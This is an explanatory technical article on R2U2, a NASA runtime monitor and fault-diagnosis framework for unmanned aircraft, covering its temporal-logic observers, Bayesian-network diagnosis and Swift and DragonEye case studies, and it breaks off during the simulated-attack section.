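# R2U2: a runtime monitor and fault-diagnosis framework for unmanned aircraft

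## What R2U2 does and why it was built

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a framework for monitoring unmanned aircraft and diagnosing their faults in flight. It reads data from an aircraft's sensors and software, checks the data against timed rules such as "reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of takeoff", and estimates which component has failed. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and their university partners started work on it in 2013. They first built it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and software versions came later.

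The group designed the framework around one aircraft, the Swift. *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, 2013) describes it as an all-electric experimental aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan, based on a high-performance sailplane. (A later overview, *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017), gives the wingspan as 13 feet, which seems too short for a sailplane.) Ames developed the Swift to test new ideas in autonomy, flight control and green aviation at full scale. It carries a flight computer, scientific payloads and the usual sensors: a barometric altimeter, an airspeed indicator, GPS, and a laser altimeter that measures height above the ground. A common data bus connects these components.

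An unmanned aerial system (UAS) consists of the aircraft, the ground station, and the radio links. The Swift had two ground stations, one link for telemetry and commands, and another link for direct piloting, according to a forum post titled *NASA « Swift » low cost unmanned aircraft*.

### Faults that testing misses

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to notice that a sensor has frozen or a program has stopped responding, so it needs another way to detect such faults. System health management means detecting, locating and diagnosing faults during operation so that the system or its operators can respond. The right response depends on the diagnosis. An aircraft that loses its radio link might simply follow a pre-programmed path, while a more serious failure might call for a controlled emergency landing somewhere remote. Most unmanned aircraft of the time had little diagnostic information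 on which to base this choice. In the longer journal version of their paper, Schumann, Rozier and colleagues (2015) give the example of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, which made only basic sanity checks on sensor data and incoming commands.

Thorough testing before flight reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Flight software has too many paths to test them all, and the aircraft may meet conditions that nobody thought to model. Model checking, a mathematical technique that examines all possible executions of a system, is also limited because systems often have more possible states than a computer can search, as Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013) point out in *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*.

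Sensors and software can also trigger faults in each other. A working sensor can deliver a value that the program handles badly, and a broken sensor can trigger a bug that has been dormant for years. Schumann and colleagues cite the first deployment of six F-22 fighters to Kadena, Japan, in 2007. When the aircraft crossed the international date line, a dormant bug crashed several of their computers. The pilots lost navigation, and the communications computer also failed, although it had no obvious connection with the date line. They got back to Hawaii by following their tankers in good weather.

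Those were crewed military jets. Unmanned aircraft are often exempt from the expensive checks that DO-178C, the software standard for commercial aviation, requires for airliners, so more bugs may remain in their software at takeoff.

### Watching without touching

Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against a formally written requirement. The monitor examines only the current execution, so it avoids the explosion of possible states, but it finds a fault only when the fault occurs.

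The monitor needs data, which programmers usually supply by instrumenting the software, which means inserting extra code that reports each relevant event. On a desktop computer this slows the program slightly. On a flight computer it can make a control loop miss deadlines that it used to meet, and it uses up scarce memory. The developer may also have to certify the software again, because certification rests on evidence about one particular program, including its timing, and the added code changes that program. Reinbacher and colleagues list recertification among their reasons for avoiding instrumentation. They add that code inside a program can miss events in the mechanical and electronic parts around it.

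One proposal was to monitor embedded systems from outside. Many of these systems already exchange data over standard interfaces, and a device attached to such a connection can record the traffic without sending anything. R2U2 takes the same approach, and its name lists three requirements for doing so.

The monitor must be **unobtrusive**. It must not change the aircraft's behavior, timing or certification status, and it must stay within the limits on size, weight, power and radio bandwidth. For the Swift, this meant a read-only connection to the data bus. Schumann and colleagues suggest a serial cable with two wires, one to receive data and one for electrical ground. Without a transmit wire, the monitor cannot send messages to the flight computer. An optical coupling can keep out electrical interference. In 2015 this interface was still a plan, and for their published results the group replayed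 recorded Swift flights on the ground as though the data were live.

The monitor must be **responsive**, which means it must detect any change in whether a rule holds within a time known in advance. Suppose the Swift has 40 seconds after the takeoff command to reach 600 feet. If it climbs too slowly, the monitor has to report the violation when the 40 seconds run out, even if the processor is busy. If it reaches 600 feet in 30 seconds, the monitor should report success at that point. According to the group, traditional monitors produce output only when a rule fails, which leaves a diagnostic program with nothing to work from until then.

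The monitor must be **realizable**, meaning that test engineers can connect it to existing equipment and change its rules without being hardware designers. Earlier hardware monitors had struggled with this requirement. An FPGA suits the other two requirements well because it runs separately from the flight computer and can evaluate many rules in parallel at every clock tick. But if each rule has its own circuit, adding a rule requires a new circuit, which can take the design tool tens of minutes to hours to produce. In R2U2, the circuits on the chip work more like a small processor for rules in general, so engineers can compile a new rule into a binary file and load it without changing the hardware. A Swift test team could therefore correct a threshold between flights.

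### From a sensor reading to a diagnosis

The Swift's barometric altimeter infers height from air pressure, and the monitor receives its latest reading at each time step. Raw readings are noisy, so a filter smooths them, for instance with a moving average. Another filter subtracts the previous reading from the current one to give a rate of climb.

The next stage turns numbers into true-or-false statements. For example, it compares the smoothed altitude with a constant to determine whether "altitude is at least 600 feet" is true. In the FPGA version, this reduces an 18-bit number to one bit, which accounts for much of the design's efficiency in later stages.

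Other blocks can do more elaborate processing. A Kalman filter predicts the aircraft's state from earlier readings and a simplified model of its motion. If the gap between prediction and measurement suddenly grows, a sensor may be faulty. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, can reveal that the aircraft has begun to oscillate.

The true/false streams then go to the temporal observers. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) adds time bounds to it. In MTL the takeoff rule reads:

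□ (command = takeoff → ◇[0, 40 s] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

The square means "always", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond with its bracket means "at some point within the next 40 seconds". An observer is an algorithm or circuit that reads the data and reports whether one such formula holds. Each report is called a verdict. R2U2 gives every formula that looks into the future two observers. One reports true, false or "maybe" at every tick, and the other reports a definite true or false as soon as the data are sufficient to determine it.

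A verdict of "false" shows that something is wrong, but often not what caused it. If the Swift is airborne and its indicated airspeed falls below stall speed, the airspeed sensor may have broken, the aircraft may be in a dangerous manoeuvre, or the engine may have died. Each requires a different response. R2U2 therefore feeds its verdicts, along with other true/false or coarsely graded readings, into a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with probability tables. Some of these variables, called health nodes, represent the condition of particular components. R2U2 uses the network to calculate how likely each component is to be healthy given the evidence, such as the probability that the altimeter works.

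R2U2 can also feed that probability back to the observers one time step later, which lets engineers write rules about component health. One such rule, from Schumann and colleagues, requires the probability that the laser altimeter is healthy to be above 0.8 when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet.

### Why the network has no sense of time

The Bayesian network in this chain is static. It relates variables at a single moment and stores nothing from earlier moments, although most of the system's rules are about time. Dynamic Bayesian networks, which are designed for this kind of problem, repeat the variables for each time step and link each copy to the next, so that one model covers both probability and time.

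The designers judged dynamic Bayesian networks impractical. The Swift's data arrive about 20 times a second or faster, so a dynamic network would have to carry information across some 800 time steps to check a 40-second rule. Schumann and colleagues argue that long time spans would need extremely large networks and that shrinking the networks would make them much less accurate. An observer can condense the same 40 seconds into one verdict, which a small static network uses like any other evidence.

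The argument is plausible for a small aircraft with little computing power, though the group's experiments did not include a comparison with a dynamic network. The division of labour also has a drawback, because the network has no memory and can use a pattern over time only if an engineer has already written a formula or chosen a filter that captures it.

Existing aerospace tools did part of this job. TEAMS, a commercial product, uses knowledge of how a system's components fit together but models neither timing nor probability. FACT tracks faults as they spread through a system over time. HyDE, another diagnosis system, runs simplified simulations of the equipment and compares them with the sensor readings. This can be powerful, but it needs more computation than a small aircraft can easily spare. R2U2 added a way to combine models, timing and probability while keeping each in a separate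 block.

### The rules themselves

The group sorted the Swift's requirements into three kinds.

*Value checks* test whether a reading is plausible or safe. For example, the battery should not supply more than 50 amperes for longer than a minute, or it may overheat.

*Relationships* connect readings that should be consistent with each other, often from different parts of the aircraft. For example, GPS altitude should track altitude measured by air pressure, and airspeed must exceed stall speed whenever the aircraft is flying.

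*Flight rules*, such as the 600-foot takeoff rule, come from aviation regulations or mission needs. They can also apply to software. For example, one rule requires the aircraft to log each control message before the message leaves its queue.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, not the Swift's real limits. Writing a correct rule is also harder than the examples suggest, and Schumann and colleagues show this with the stall-speed rule. Their formula treats the aircraft as airborne when it is higher than the runway. If the airfield is on a hill and the aircraft flies down into a valley, the formula treats it as being on the ground, so a stall there would not violate the rule, however carefully the hardware was built.

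### Where it came from

R2U2 grew out of two lines of work that came together at Ames. One was a NASA project on software health management, which used Bayesian networks to diagnose faults in flight software. Johann Schumann, employed at Ames by the contractor SGT, had worked on it with Ole Mengshoel of Carnegie Mellon University and Timmy Mbaya, later at the University of Southern California. All three co-wrote the 2013 paper, and a NASA grant for software and system health management helped fund it.

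The other line of work came from the Vienna University of Technology, where Thomas Reinbacher was building hardware monitors for embedded systems. The monitor that Reinbacher and colleagues described in 2013 already ran on an FPGA, did not interfere with the monitored system and accepted new rules without a new circuit. But its rules could refer only to the past, such as "if the system leaves idle mode, it must have received a signal in the past 50 clock cycles". Flight rules such as the takeoff rule refer to the future, so they needed new observers. Reinbacher (2013), in the dissertation *Analysis of embedded real-time systems at runtime*, combined temporal observers and Bayesian diagnosis in one hardware unit and tested it on recorded data from a NASA aircraft. An Austrian research grant supported Reinbacher's share of the work.

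Kristin Rozier, then at Ames, had a background in temporal logic and formal verification, and Corey Ippolito, also at Ames, had helped develop the Swift. Rozier and Schumann recall that the collaboration began with the wish for a health management system "that could really fly", meaning one that could satisfy the certification rules.

A seedling grant from the NASA Aeronautics Research Institute in 2014 supported the first hardware implementation, with Rozier as principal investigator and Schumann as co-investigator. According to the announcement of NASA's *2014 Seedling Seminar*, these grants fund early-stage aviation concepts and go to teams led by NASA civil servants. *Intelligent hardware-enabled sensor and software safety and health management for autonomous UAS* (Rozier, Schumann and Ippolito, 2015), the project's 114-page technical report, covers work from November 2013 to December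 2014. By the time the journal version of the first paper came out in June 2015, Rozier had moved to the University of Cincinnati. One of the group's next goals at that point was a flight with the monitor running aboard the Swift.

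## How the temporal logic observers work

The takeoff rule depends on data that have not arrived yet, unlike the past-time rules of Reinbacher and colleagues. When the Swift receives the takeoff command, nobody can tell whether it will reach 600 feet in the next 40 seconds. Most of the design of R2U2's observers follows from the need to produce useful output in the meantime.

### The operators

MTL, as R2U2 uses it, divides time into steps. A step is usually one tick of the system clock, though Rozier and Schumann note that the group has also used seconds. Each temporal operator has an interval [a, b], which counts steps forward from the present one. At step n:

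- □[a, b] p ("always") holds if p is true at every step from n + a to n + b.
- ◇[a, b] p ("eventually") holds if p is true at one or more of those steps.
- p U[a, b] q ("p until q") holds if q is true at one of those steps and p is true at every step from n up to the one before it.

The Swift's logging rule uses "until" to require that a control message stay in its queue until the software has written it to the file system. The group also used "until" in the battery rule, "current above 50 amperes until current at or below 50 amperes", with a limit of 29 seconds. "Eventually" with the same limit would have been equivalent, since a current that has not yet dropped to 50 amperes must be above it.

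Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same operators without intervals, so "always" means forever. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues point out in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) that a monitor can catch a violation of an unbounded "always" but can never confirm that the rule holds, because it would have to watch forever. With an unbounded "eventually", a monitor can confirm that the rule holds but can never catch a violation. For example, the rule "the aircraft eventually lands" can never fail, because there is always more time in which to land.

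Mission-time LTL, which R2U2's designers defined in 2014, solves both problems by putting a finite bound on time. The engineer chooses a mission length t_m, and every unbounded □, ◇ and U becomes the corresponding MTL operator with the interval [0, t_m]. For a two-hour flight at 20 steps a second, t_m is 144,000 steps.

Later papers shorten the name to MLTL, give each operator its own finite interval, and change the meaning of "until". In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues require p to hold only from step n + a onwards, while the MTL definition requires it from step n. The definitions agree when a is zero, as it is in the battery and logging rules. When a is greater than zero, the same data could satisfy a rule under the MLTL definition and violate it under the MTL one.

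### The takeoff rule in steps

At 20 steps a second, 40 seconds is 800 steps, so the takeoff rule becomes:

□[0, t_m] (command = takeoff → ◇[0, 800] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

The outer "always" cannot be confirmed until the mission ends, so the useful output in flight is the stream of verdicts on the part in brackets, one for each step. Suppose the takeoff command arrives at step 1,000. If the Swift reaches 600 feet at step 1,600, the monitor can report then that the verdict for step 1,000 is true. If the Swift has not reached 600 feet by step 1,800, the verdict is false. At a step with no takeoff command, the implication is true whatever the altitude.

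The formula works as intended only if the takeoff command is a brief signal. If the command variable stays at "takeoff" for the whole flight, every time step starts a new 40-second deadline, and the formula fails once the aircraft has spent 40 seconds below 600 feet while descending to land.

### Why each formula gets two observers

The asynchronous observer gives only definite verdicts. It outputs each verdict paired with the step it applies to, such as (true, 1000). It may output nothing until the data determine a verdict, which could take 40 seconds after a takeoff command. Other systems on board may need a value at every tick, and they cannot easily tell whether a monitor that outputs nothing has no verdict yet or has crashed.

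The synchronous observer fills this gap by reporting true, false or maybe for the current step at every tick. According to Rozier and Schumann, these regular reports show that the monitor is still running, provide a simple check on the asynchronous observer, and suit equipment that runs on a fixed schedule. R2U2 can also use "maybe" as evidence in its Bayesian network.

The group's 2014 example uses the rule "pitch stays at or above 5 degrees for the next 5 steps", written □[0, 5] (pitch ≥ 5°). The pitch meets this threshold from step 3 to step 10 and falls below it at step 11.

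| Step | Pitch at or above 5°? | Asynchronous observer | Synchronous observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | yes | no output | maybe |
| 8 | yes | (true, 3) | maybe |
| 9 | yes | (true, 4) | maybe |
| 10 | yes | (true, 5) | maybe |
| 11 | no | (false, 11) | false |

The rule holds at step 3 if the pitch is high at steps 3 to 8, so the asynchronous observer cannot confirm it before step 8. The previous verdict was for step 5, so the single output (false, 11) at step 11 covers steps 6 to 11. The rule fails at all six steps because their windows all include the low reading at step 11.

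The asynchronous algorithm does this without storing the past readings. It needs only two time-stamp registers, however long the window is. One records the step at which the condition last changed from false to true, which is 3 in this example. The other records the step after the latest input, so that the observer can date the next change correctly. When a true input arrives for step t, the observer compares t − 5 with the first register. At step 7 the result is 2, which is before the pitch rose, so there is no output. At step 8 the result is 3, so the condition has held long enough and the observer outputs (true, 3). When an input is false, the observer outputs false with the same time stamp.

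This version of the "always" algorithm covers intervals that start at zero. The 2014 design had a second algorithm for other intervals, and Kempa and colleagues later replaced both with a single algorithm.

The synchronous observer is simpler still, because it considers only the present step. If the pitch is low now, the observer reports false. If the pitch is high, it could still drop within the next five steps, so the observer reports maybe and can never report true for this rule. For the takeoff rule, once the command is given, the observer reports maybe if the aircraft is below 600 feet and true otherwise. It never reports false for that rule, so only the asynchronous observer can report a failed takeoff.

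A synchronous observer can do better if it stores more. Kenwright and colleagues compile rules into observers that track one starting step until they can decide whether the rule holds from it. They tested a cruise controller in a simulated emergency stop with the rule □[2, 6] ◇[1, 4] (gap ≥ 6 m), which requires that, for each of steps 2 to 6, the gap to the car in front be at least 6 m at some point one to four steps later. The answer can take up to ten steps because the delays of nested operators add up. In the test, the observer reported "unknown" until step 7 and then "true".

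Any observer must sometimes wait for a formula's time window to end before giving a verdict. One bad reading is enough to refute an "always" formula, and one good reading is enough to confirm an "eventually" formula, but confirming an "always" or refuting an "eventually" takes the whole window. For example, if an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds, a pilot might see after 20 seconds that it clearly will not, but the observer reports the violation only after 40.

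### Building a formula from parts

R2U2 breaks each formula into a tree with one observer for each operator. The true/false streams from the sensors enter at the bottom, each observer passes its verdicts to the one above, and the verdict on the whole formula comes out at the top.

The compiler first rewrites the formula so that the hardware needs fewer kinds of observer. "Eventually p" becomes "not always not p", and "p implies q" becomes "not (p and not q)". Take the formula "s1 implies (s2 within 10 steps or s3 within 100 steps)":

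s1 → (◇[0, 10] s2 ∨ ◇[0, 100] s3)

After rewriting it becomes:

¬(s1 ∧ (□[0, 10] ¬s2 ∧ □[0, 100] ¬s3))

This has seven operators, and so seven observers: three for "not", two for "and" and two for "always".

An observer for "not" flips each verdict as it arrives. An observer for "and" has two inputs, whose verdicts on the same step may arrive at different times. The verdict on s1 for step 50 is available at step 50, but the verdict on the s3 branch for step 50 may not arrive until step 150. The "and" observer has to combine verdicts about the same step, so it stores the early ones in a queue until the matching verdicts arrive. "Until" also has two inputs and needs queues for the same reason. If one input to an "and" is already false for a step, the observer can report false without waiting for the other.

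Each queue must be long enough to cover the longest delay on the opposite input:

| Input | Longest delay on the opposite input | Queue size |
|---|---|---|
| s1, into the outer "and" | 100 | 100 |
| Inner "and", into the outer "and" | 0 | 0 |
| s2 branch, into the inner "and" | 100 | 100 |
| s3 branch, into the inner "and" | 10 | 10 |

The s2 branch needs more than 90 places, even though it has a delay of its own. If s2 is true at the current step, the branch settles immediately, and its verdict may then have to wait the full 100 steps.

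R2U2 also merges repeated verdicts. When a new verdict matches the last one in the queue, the hardware overwrites the old time stamp instead of adding an entry, so (true, 3), (true, 4) and (true, 5) become (true, 5). This loses no information, because each entry covers every step since the previous entry. A signal that rarely changes, such as "command = takeoff", therefore fills very little of its queue. The designers still have to reserve the full length in case a signal changes at every step.

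*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a software monitor keeps a table with a row for each step in the formula's time span and a column for each operator, and updates it whenever new data arrive. For the takeoff rule the table would have about 800 rows, and the work at each step typically grows with the table's size. An R2U2 observer instead processes each new verdict once and passes on the result.

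### Memory and circuit size

The group proved in 2014 that each observer algorithm implements the meaning of its operator, and it also proved limits on the resources that the observers need. (The proofs concern the algorithms. Rozier and Schumann acknowledged in 2017 that the group had not extensively checked the implementations against them.)

For the asynchronous observers of a formula, the memory in bits is at most:

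(2 + ⌈log₂ n⌉) × 2mp

Here n is the time stamp, m is the number of two-input observers, and p is the longest delay along any branch of the tree. The first factor is the size in bits of one queue entry, which holds a time stamp and two further bits. The second is the number of entries, counting two queues of length p for each two-input observer. For the formula with s1, s2 and s3, m is 2 and p is 100, so with time stamps up to 2³² the limit is 34 × 400, or 13,600 bits. The queues in the table have room for 210 entries, or 7,140 bits, so the limit is nearly twice what this example needs.

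The synchronous observers have no queues, and each needs at most 11 logic gates. The seven observers in the example therefore need at most 77 gates.

These numbers are small, but the memory grows in proportion to the time bounds. The FPGA version that Schumann and colleagues describe uses 18-bit time stamps, which last about 3 hours and 38 minutes at 20 steps a second. With these time stamps, the takeoff rule needs at most 32,000 bits. The same article also gives a version of the rule that allows five minutes to reach 600 feet instead of 40 seconds, which raises the limit to 240,000 bits. Longer steps reduce the memory needed. At one step a second, the five-minute rule needs at most 12,000 bits, but the monitor might detect a violation up to a second late.

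When Kempa and colleagues later fitted R2U2 into the spare space on a robot's FPGA, they expected the chip to run out of memory blocks before logic. They call this "the price of reconfigurability", because a monitor that accepts new rules must reserve memory for rules nobody has written yet.

### Loading a new rule

The usual way to monitor a temporal formula is to translate it into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In hardware, a tool turns the automaton into a circuit. For example, MBAC builds monitors this way from formulas in PSL, a language for specifying hardware properties. A different formula gives a different automaton, so the engineer has to run the slow synthesis process again.

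Engineers load a binary file that sets up general-purpose observers already on the chip, so R2U2 has no separate automaton for each formula. Kempa and colleagues show compiled formulas as short lists of instructions, each of which applies one operator to earlier results. Written this way, the takeoff rule has six instructions: load "altitude ≥ 600 ft", negate it, apply "always" over [0, 800], load "command = takeoff", combine the two with "and", and negate the result. To allow 60 seconds instead of 40, an engineer changes 800 to 1,200 and sends the new file.

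This flexibility has limits. Engineers fix the queue memory and the width of the time stamps when they first build the circuit, so a rule with a very long time bound may not fit. The flexibility also applies mainly to the temporal formulas. Rozier and Schumann explain that, in the FPGA version, the specification of the signal filters produced hardware description code, and engineers had to write additional filters from scratch. A rule that needs a new kind of filter would probably still require running the synthesis tool again.

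Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2019), in *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, instead describe a compiler that builds a separate circuit for each specification, with only the operations that specification uses. The monitors in their case studies ran on small boards and drew less than 2 watts. They also argue that temporal logic is too limited for many realistic rules because its verdicts are only yes or no. Their language, RTLola, can directly express "fewer than ten GPS readings in the last two seconds". In R2U2, a filter would have to count the readings before the observers could use the result.

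Hebballi and colleagues want to keep the rules changeable without using an FPGA. Their monitor uses standard cells, the ready-made gates from which manufacturers build ordinary chips, so it could share a chip with a processor and check every instruction. They adopt the same tree structure as R2U2's 2014 design but criticise its building blocks. They say that design has a separate type of block for each operator, puts a fixed number of each type on the FPGA, and changes the connections between them for each new formula. A chip with two "until" blocks therefore could not run a formula with three "until" operators, even if other blocks were idle.

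In their own design, all the processing units are identical, and any of them can help implement any operator. The largest version has 16 units and handles 16 input variables and time bounds of up to 256 steps. It occupies 0.55 square millimetres and runs at 1.25 gigahertz, far faster than a typical FPGA. In a simulation of a four-unit version, loading a new formula took 41 clock cycles.

The criticism may apply less to later versions of R2U2, which Rozier and Schumann describe as special-purpose processors running compiled formulas. Hebballi and colleagues compare the designs by their structure and do not report running them side by side. Their monitor is fast, but at 20 steps a second, 256 steps last less than 13 seconds, so the Swift's 40-second takeoff rule would fit only with longer steps. The monitor also delivers each verdict after a fixed delay that depends on the formula's longest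 window. If the Swift reached 600 feet after 30 seconds, R2U2's asynchronous observer could report success then, but this monitor would take at least 40 seconds.

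## How Bayesian networks turn verdicts into a diagnosis

If the takeoff rule fails, the Swift may have climbed too slowly, or its altimeter may have failed. The Bayesian network calculates how likely each explanation is, given the other evidence at that moment.

### Nodes and tables

The networks contain a few standard kinds of node. A *sensor node* holds an input that might be wrong, such as an altimeter reading or an observer's verdict. A *command node* holds an input the engineers treat as certain, such as the current flight mode. A *status node* represents something R2U2 cannot observe directly, such as whether the aircraft is really ascending. A *health node* represents whether a component works, and the probability that it does is the network's main output.

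Arrows run from causes to effects. An altimeter's reading depends on the aircraft's true motion and on whether the altimeter works, so its sensor node has one arrow from a status node for the motion and another from a health node for the altimeter. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states.

Schumann and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reads "low" or "high" and is healthy with probability 0.99. When the equipment's status is "down", a healthy sensor reads "high" 99% of the time, and a faulty one reads "high" half the time. If the status is certainly "down" and the sensor reads "low", the weight for a healthy sensor is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the weight for a faulty one is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The probability that the sensor is healthy is 0.0099 / 0.0149, or about 0.66. The sensor probably still works, even though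 a healthy sensor rarely gives this reading, because faults are also rare.

### Compiling the network

General methods for Bayesian networks can take an unpredictable amount of time, which is a problem on an aircraft. R2U2's tools therefore compile each network before the flight into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed graph of additions and multiplications. For the small example, the circuit computes:

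f = λ_healthy × 0.99 × (0.01 × λ_low + 0.99 × λ_high) + λ_faulty × 0.01 × (0.5 × λ_low + 0.5 × λ_high)

Each indicator λ is 1 if the evidence allows its state and 0 if it rules that state out. When the sensor reads "low", λ_low is 1 and λ_high is 0. Nobody has observed the sensor's health, so λ_healthy and λ_faulty are both 1.

R2U2 evaluates the circuit in two passes. The pass up, from the inputs to the top, gives f = 0.0149, which is the probability of the evidence, Pr(e). The pass down gives the derivative of f with respect to each indicator, meaning how much f changes when that indicator changes. For λ_healthy the derivative is 0.0099. The probability of any state x then follows from:

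Pr(x | e) = (1 / Pr(e)) × ∂f/∂λ_x

This gives 0.66 again. A single downward pass produces the derivatives for every indicator, so R2U2 gets the probabilities for all the health nodes together.

Written out in full, f has one term for every combination of states. The Swift's altimeter network has five variables with two states and one with three, which makes 96 terms, and each additional two-state variable doubles that number. The compiled circuit is usually much smaller because it shares common factors, as the brackets do in the example. Its size is fixed before takeoff, and R2U2 performs the same operations regardless of the sensor readings, so engineers can work out the running time in advance.

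### The circuit on the chip

The group built an FPGA unit called µBayes to evaluate these circuits. Its identical computing blocks can each perform up to three operations, with the results of two feeding the third. This suits arithmetic circuits, whose levels alternate between addition and multiplication. A master unit sends the evidence to the blocks and combines their results. It computes 1 / Pr(e) while the blocks carry out the downward pass.

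A compiler on the ground turns each arithmetic circuit into a program for the blocks, so engineers can load a new network without running the synthesis tool. An earlier FPGA design by Kulesza and Tylman followed the structure of one network, so any change to the network required a new hardware circuit.

Schumann and colleagues reported these figures in 2013 for a version with seven computing blocks on an Altera Cyclone IV chip:

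| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Logic elements | 25,719 (22.5% of the chip) |
| Memory | 20,160 bits (0.5% of the chip) |
| Maximum clock speed | 115 MHz |
| Number format | 18-bit fixed point |
| Speed on the altimeter network | 660 evaluations a second |

Fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary places and need simpler hardware than floating-point numbers. With 18 bits, the smallest step is about 0.000004. That is precise enough for the altimeter network, but in a large network the probability of an unlikely combination of evidence could be so small that it rounds to zero.

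Aircraft control loops typically run at 50 to 200 updates a second, so 660 evaluations a second is easily fast enough. The rate is less impressive given that the network has only six variables. Each evaluation takes about 174,000 clock cycles, which suggests that arithmetic takes up only a small part of the time.

### The Swift's altimeters

The laser altimeter failed for a while during one of the Swift's test flights, and the group replayed the recorded data through R2U2 on the ground. Filters reduce each altimeter's readings to "ascending" or "descending", and the network compares these with the vertical speed from the inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion.

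The published tables contain these probabilities:

- Before any evidence, the aircraft is equally likely to be ascending or descending. The laser altimeter is healthy with probability 0.7 and the barometric altimeter with probability 0.9.
- A healthy altimeter always gives the true direction. A faulty one gives either direction with probability 0.5.
- The inertial sensors give the true direction with probability 0.7, the wrong one with probability 0.1, and no clear direction with probability 0.2.

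Suppose the laser altimeter indicates a descent while the barometric altimeter and the inertial sensors indicate an ascent. Calculated by hand from the published tables, the probability that the barometric altimeter indicates an ascent is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if the aircraft is ascending. If the aircraft is descending, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the altimeter then indicates an ascent only when it is faulty.

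| True motion | Laser altimeter | Motion × inertial × barometer × laser | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | healthy | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 × (0.7 × 0) | 0 |
| Ascending | faulty | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 × (0.3 × 0.5) | 0.049875 |
| Descending | healthy | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × (0.7 × 1) | 0.00175 |
| Descending | faulty | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × (0.3 × 0.5) | 0.000375 |

The total weight is 0.00175 for a healthy laser altimeter and 0.05025 for a faulty one. The probability that the laser altimeter is healthy therefore falls from 0.70 to about 0.03. The same method gives a probability of about 0.91 that the barometric altimeter is healthy.

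On the flight data, the group reported a fall from 70% to 8%. The group describes the printed network as an excerpt, which may explain the difference. For example, the group's block diagram has separate inputs for vertical speed and pitch, while the printed network has one node for all the inertial sensors.

The test covered one failure on one recorded flight, so it did not measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Judging by the tables, the network would also be wrong in some situations. The laser altimeter measures height above the ground, and the barometric altimeter measures height above sea level. If the Swift climbs gently over a steeper hillside, its height above the ground falls while its height above sea level rises. Both altimeters would be working, but the network would receive the same evidence as in the example and give the laser altimeter a 3% chance of being healthy.

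A laser altimeter stuck at one value could cause the opposite error. The filter in the 2015 model counts a rate of zero as "ascending", so during a climb the stuck altimeter would appear to agree with the other sensors.

### The magnetometer that grounded the Swift

The Swift also carried a fluxgate magnetometer, which measured the strength and direction of the Earth's magnetic field and sent its data to the payload computer over a serial link. During flight tests, a fault disrupted vital data transmissions to the ground, and the Swift stayed grounded for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. The cause was a subtle configuration mismatch that made internal buffers overflow, so a growing number of corrupted packets reached the payload computer.

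Rozier and Schumann describe a model of this system with six temporal rules. One requires the magnetometer to send between 63 and 66 packets a second. Another checks that the magnetic reading changes when the aircraft turns about any axis. A single mismatch could be noise, so this rule fails only after three mismatches, each within 100 seconds of the one before.

The verdicts on the six rules go to a Bayesian network with five health nodes. One represents the magnetometer, and the other four represent communication faults, two on the magnetometer's side of the link and two on the flight computer's side. Several faults can break the same rule, so the network has to use the combination of verdicts.

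In most of the failure scenarios the group tried, the network clearly separated the possible causes. It could not distinguish a magnetometer fault from a receiver underrun, in which the flight computer's receiver runs short of data, because both produced the same verdicts. Rozier and Schumann used prior probabilities to choose between them, since a sensor failure is more likely than that transmission fault. This is a reasonable way to decide where an engineer should look first, but the network will favour the magnetometer every time this pattern appears, even when the receiver is at fault. Telling the two apart would require another rule or signal.

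The group ran the model on the original data the Swift recorded. They report that R2U2 diagnosed the buffer problem in real time and could have prevented the delay, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also built the model around a fault that engineers had already found, so it is unclear whether a model written before the flight would have included the right rules.

### A fault that starts in the software

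Software faults can be harder to trace because the symptoms may appear away from the fault. Schumann and colleagues designed a deliberately flawed flight computer to show this. All its components exchange messages through one queue, and the computer writes a record of each message to its file system before continuing. As the file system fills up, the computer takes longer to find free space for each record. Messages wait in the queue, the control loop falls behind, and the aircraft begins to pitch up and down, even though no component reports an error.

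The group tested this case in simulation, starting with an almost full file system. The aircraft began to oscillate after about 30 seconds. A little after 100 seconds, the probability that the software was healthy dropped sharply, while the sensors and actuators still appeared healthy. The diagnosis correctly pointed to the software, but it came about 70 seconds after the oscillations started. It was also not very specific, because the separate health values for the file system and the message queue barely fell. The group reported one simulated run and no error rates.

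### Simulated attacks on the DragonEye

An attack can look much like a fault. In 2015 Rozier and Schumann, with Patrick Moosbrugger, adapted R2U2 to detect attacks on the DragonEye, a NASA aircraft with a 1.1-metre wingspan. Its open-source autopilot did not by default encrypt commands from the ground. They ran most tests in software simulation or on the aircraft's flight computer in a laboratory. The temporal observers ran on an FPGA, and a conventional processor evaluated the arithmetic circuits.

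The connection to the aircraft was less strict than the one planned for the Swift. R2U2 took its data from the flight software, which sent values five times a second through a low-priority task that the group had added. This task put little load on the flight computer, but it was still extra code.

**Dangerous commands.** Ground operators can change the settings of the autopilot's control loops by radio. In this test, an attacker set one of them extremely high, and the aircraft began to oscillate. Setting changes are normally legitimate, and turbulence can also cause oscillations, so the rule required a setting change followed by an oscillation lasting 300 time steps, or one minute. R2U2 detected this pattern, but it could not confirm the attack until the aircraft had oscillated for the full minute.

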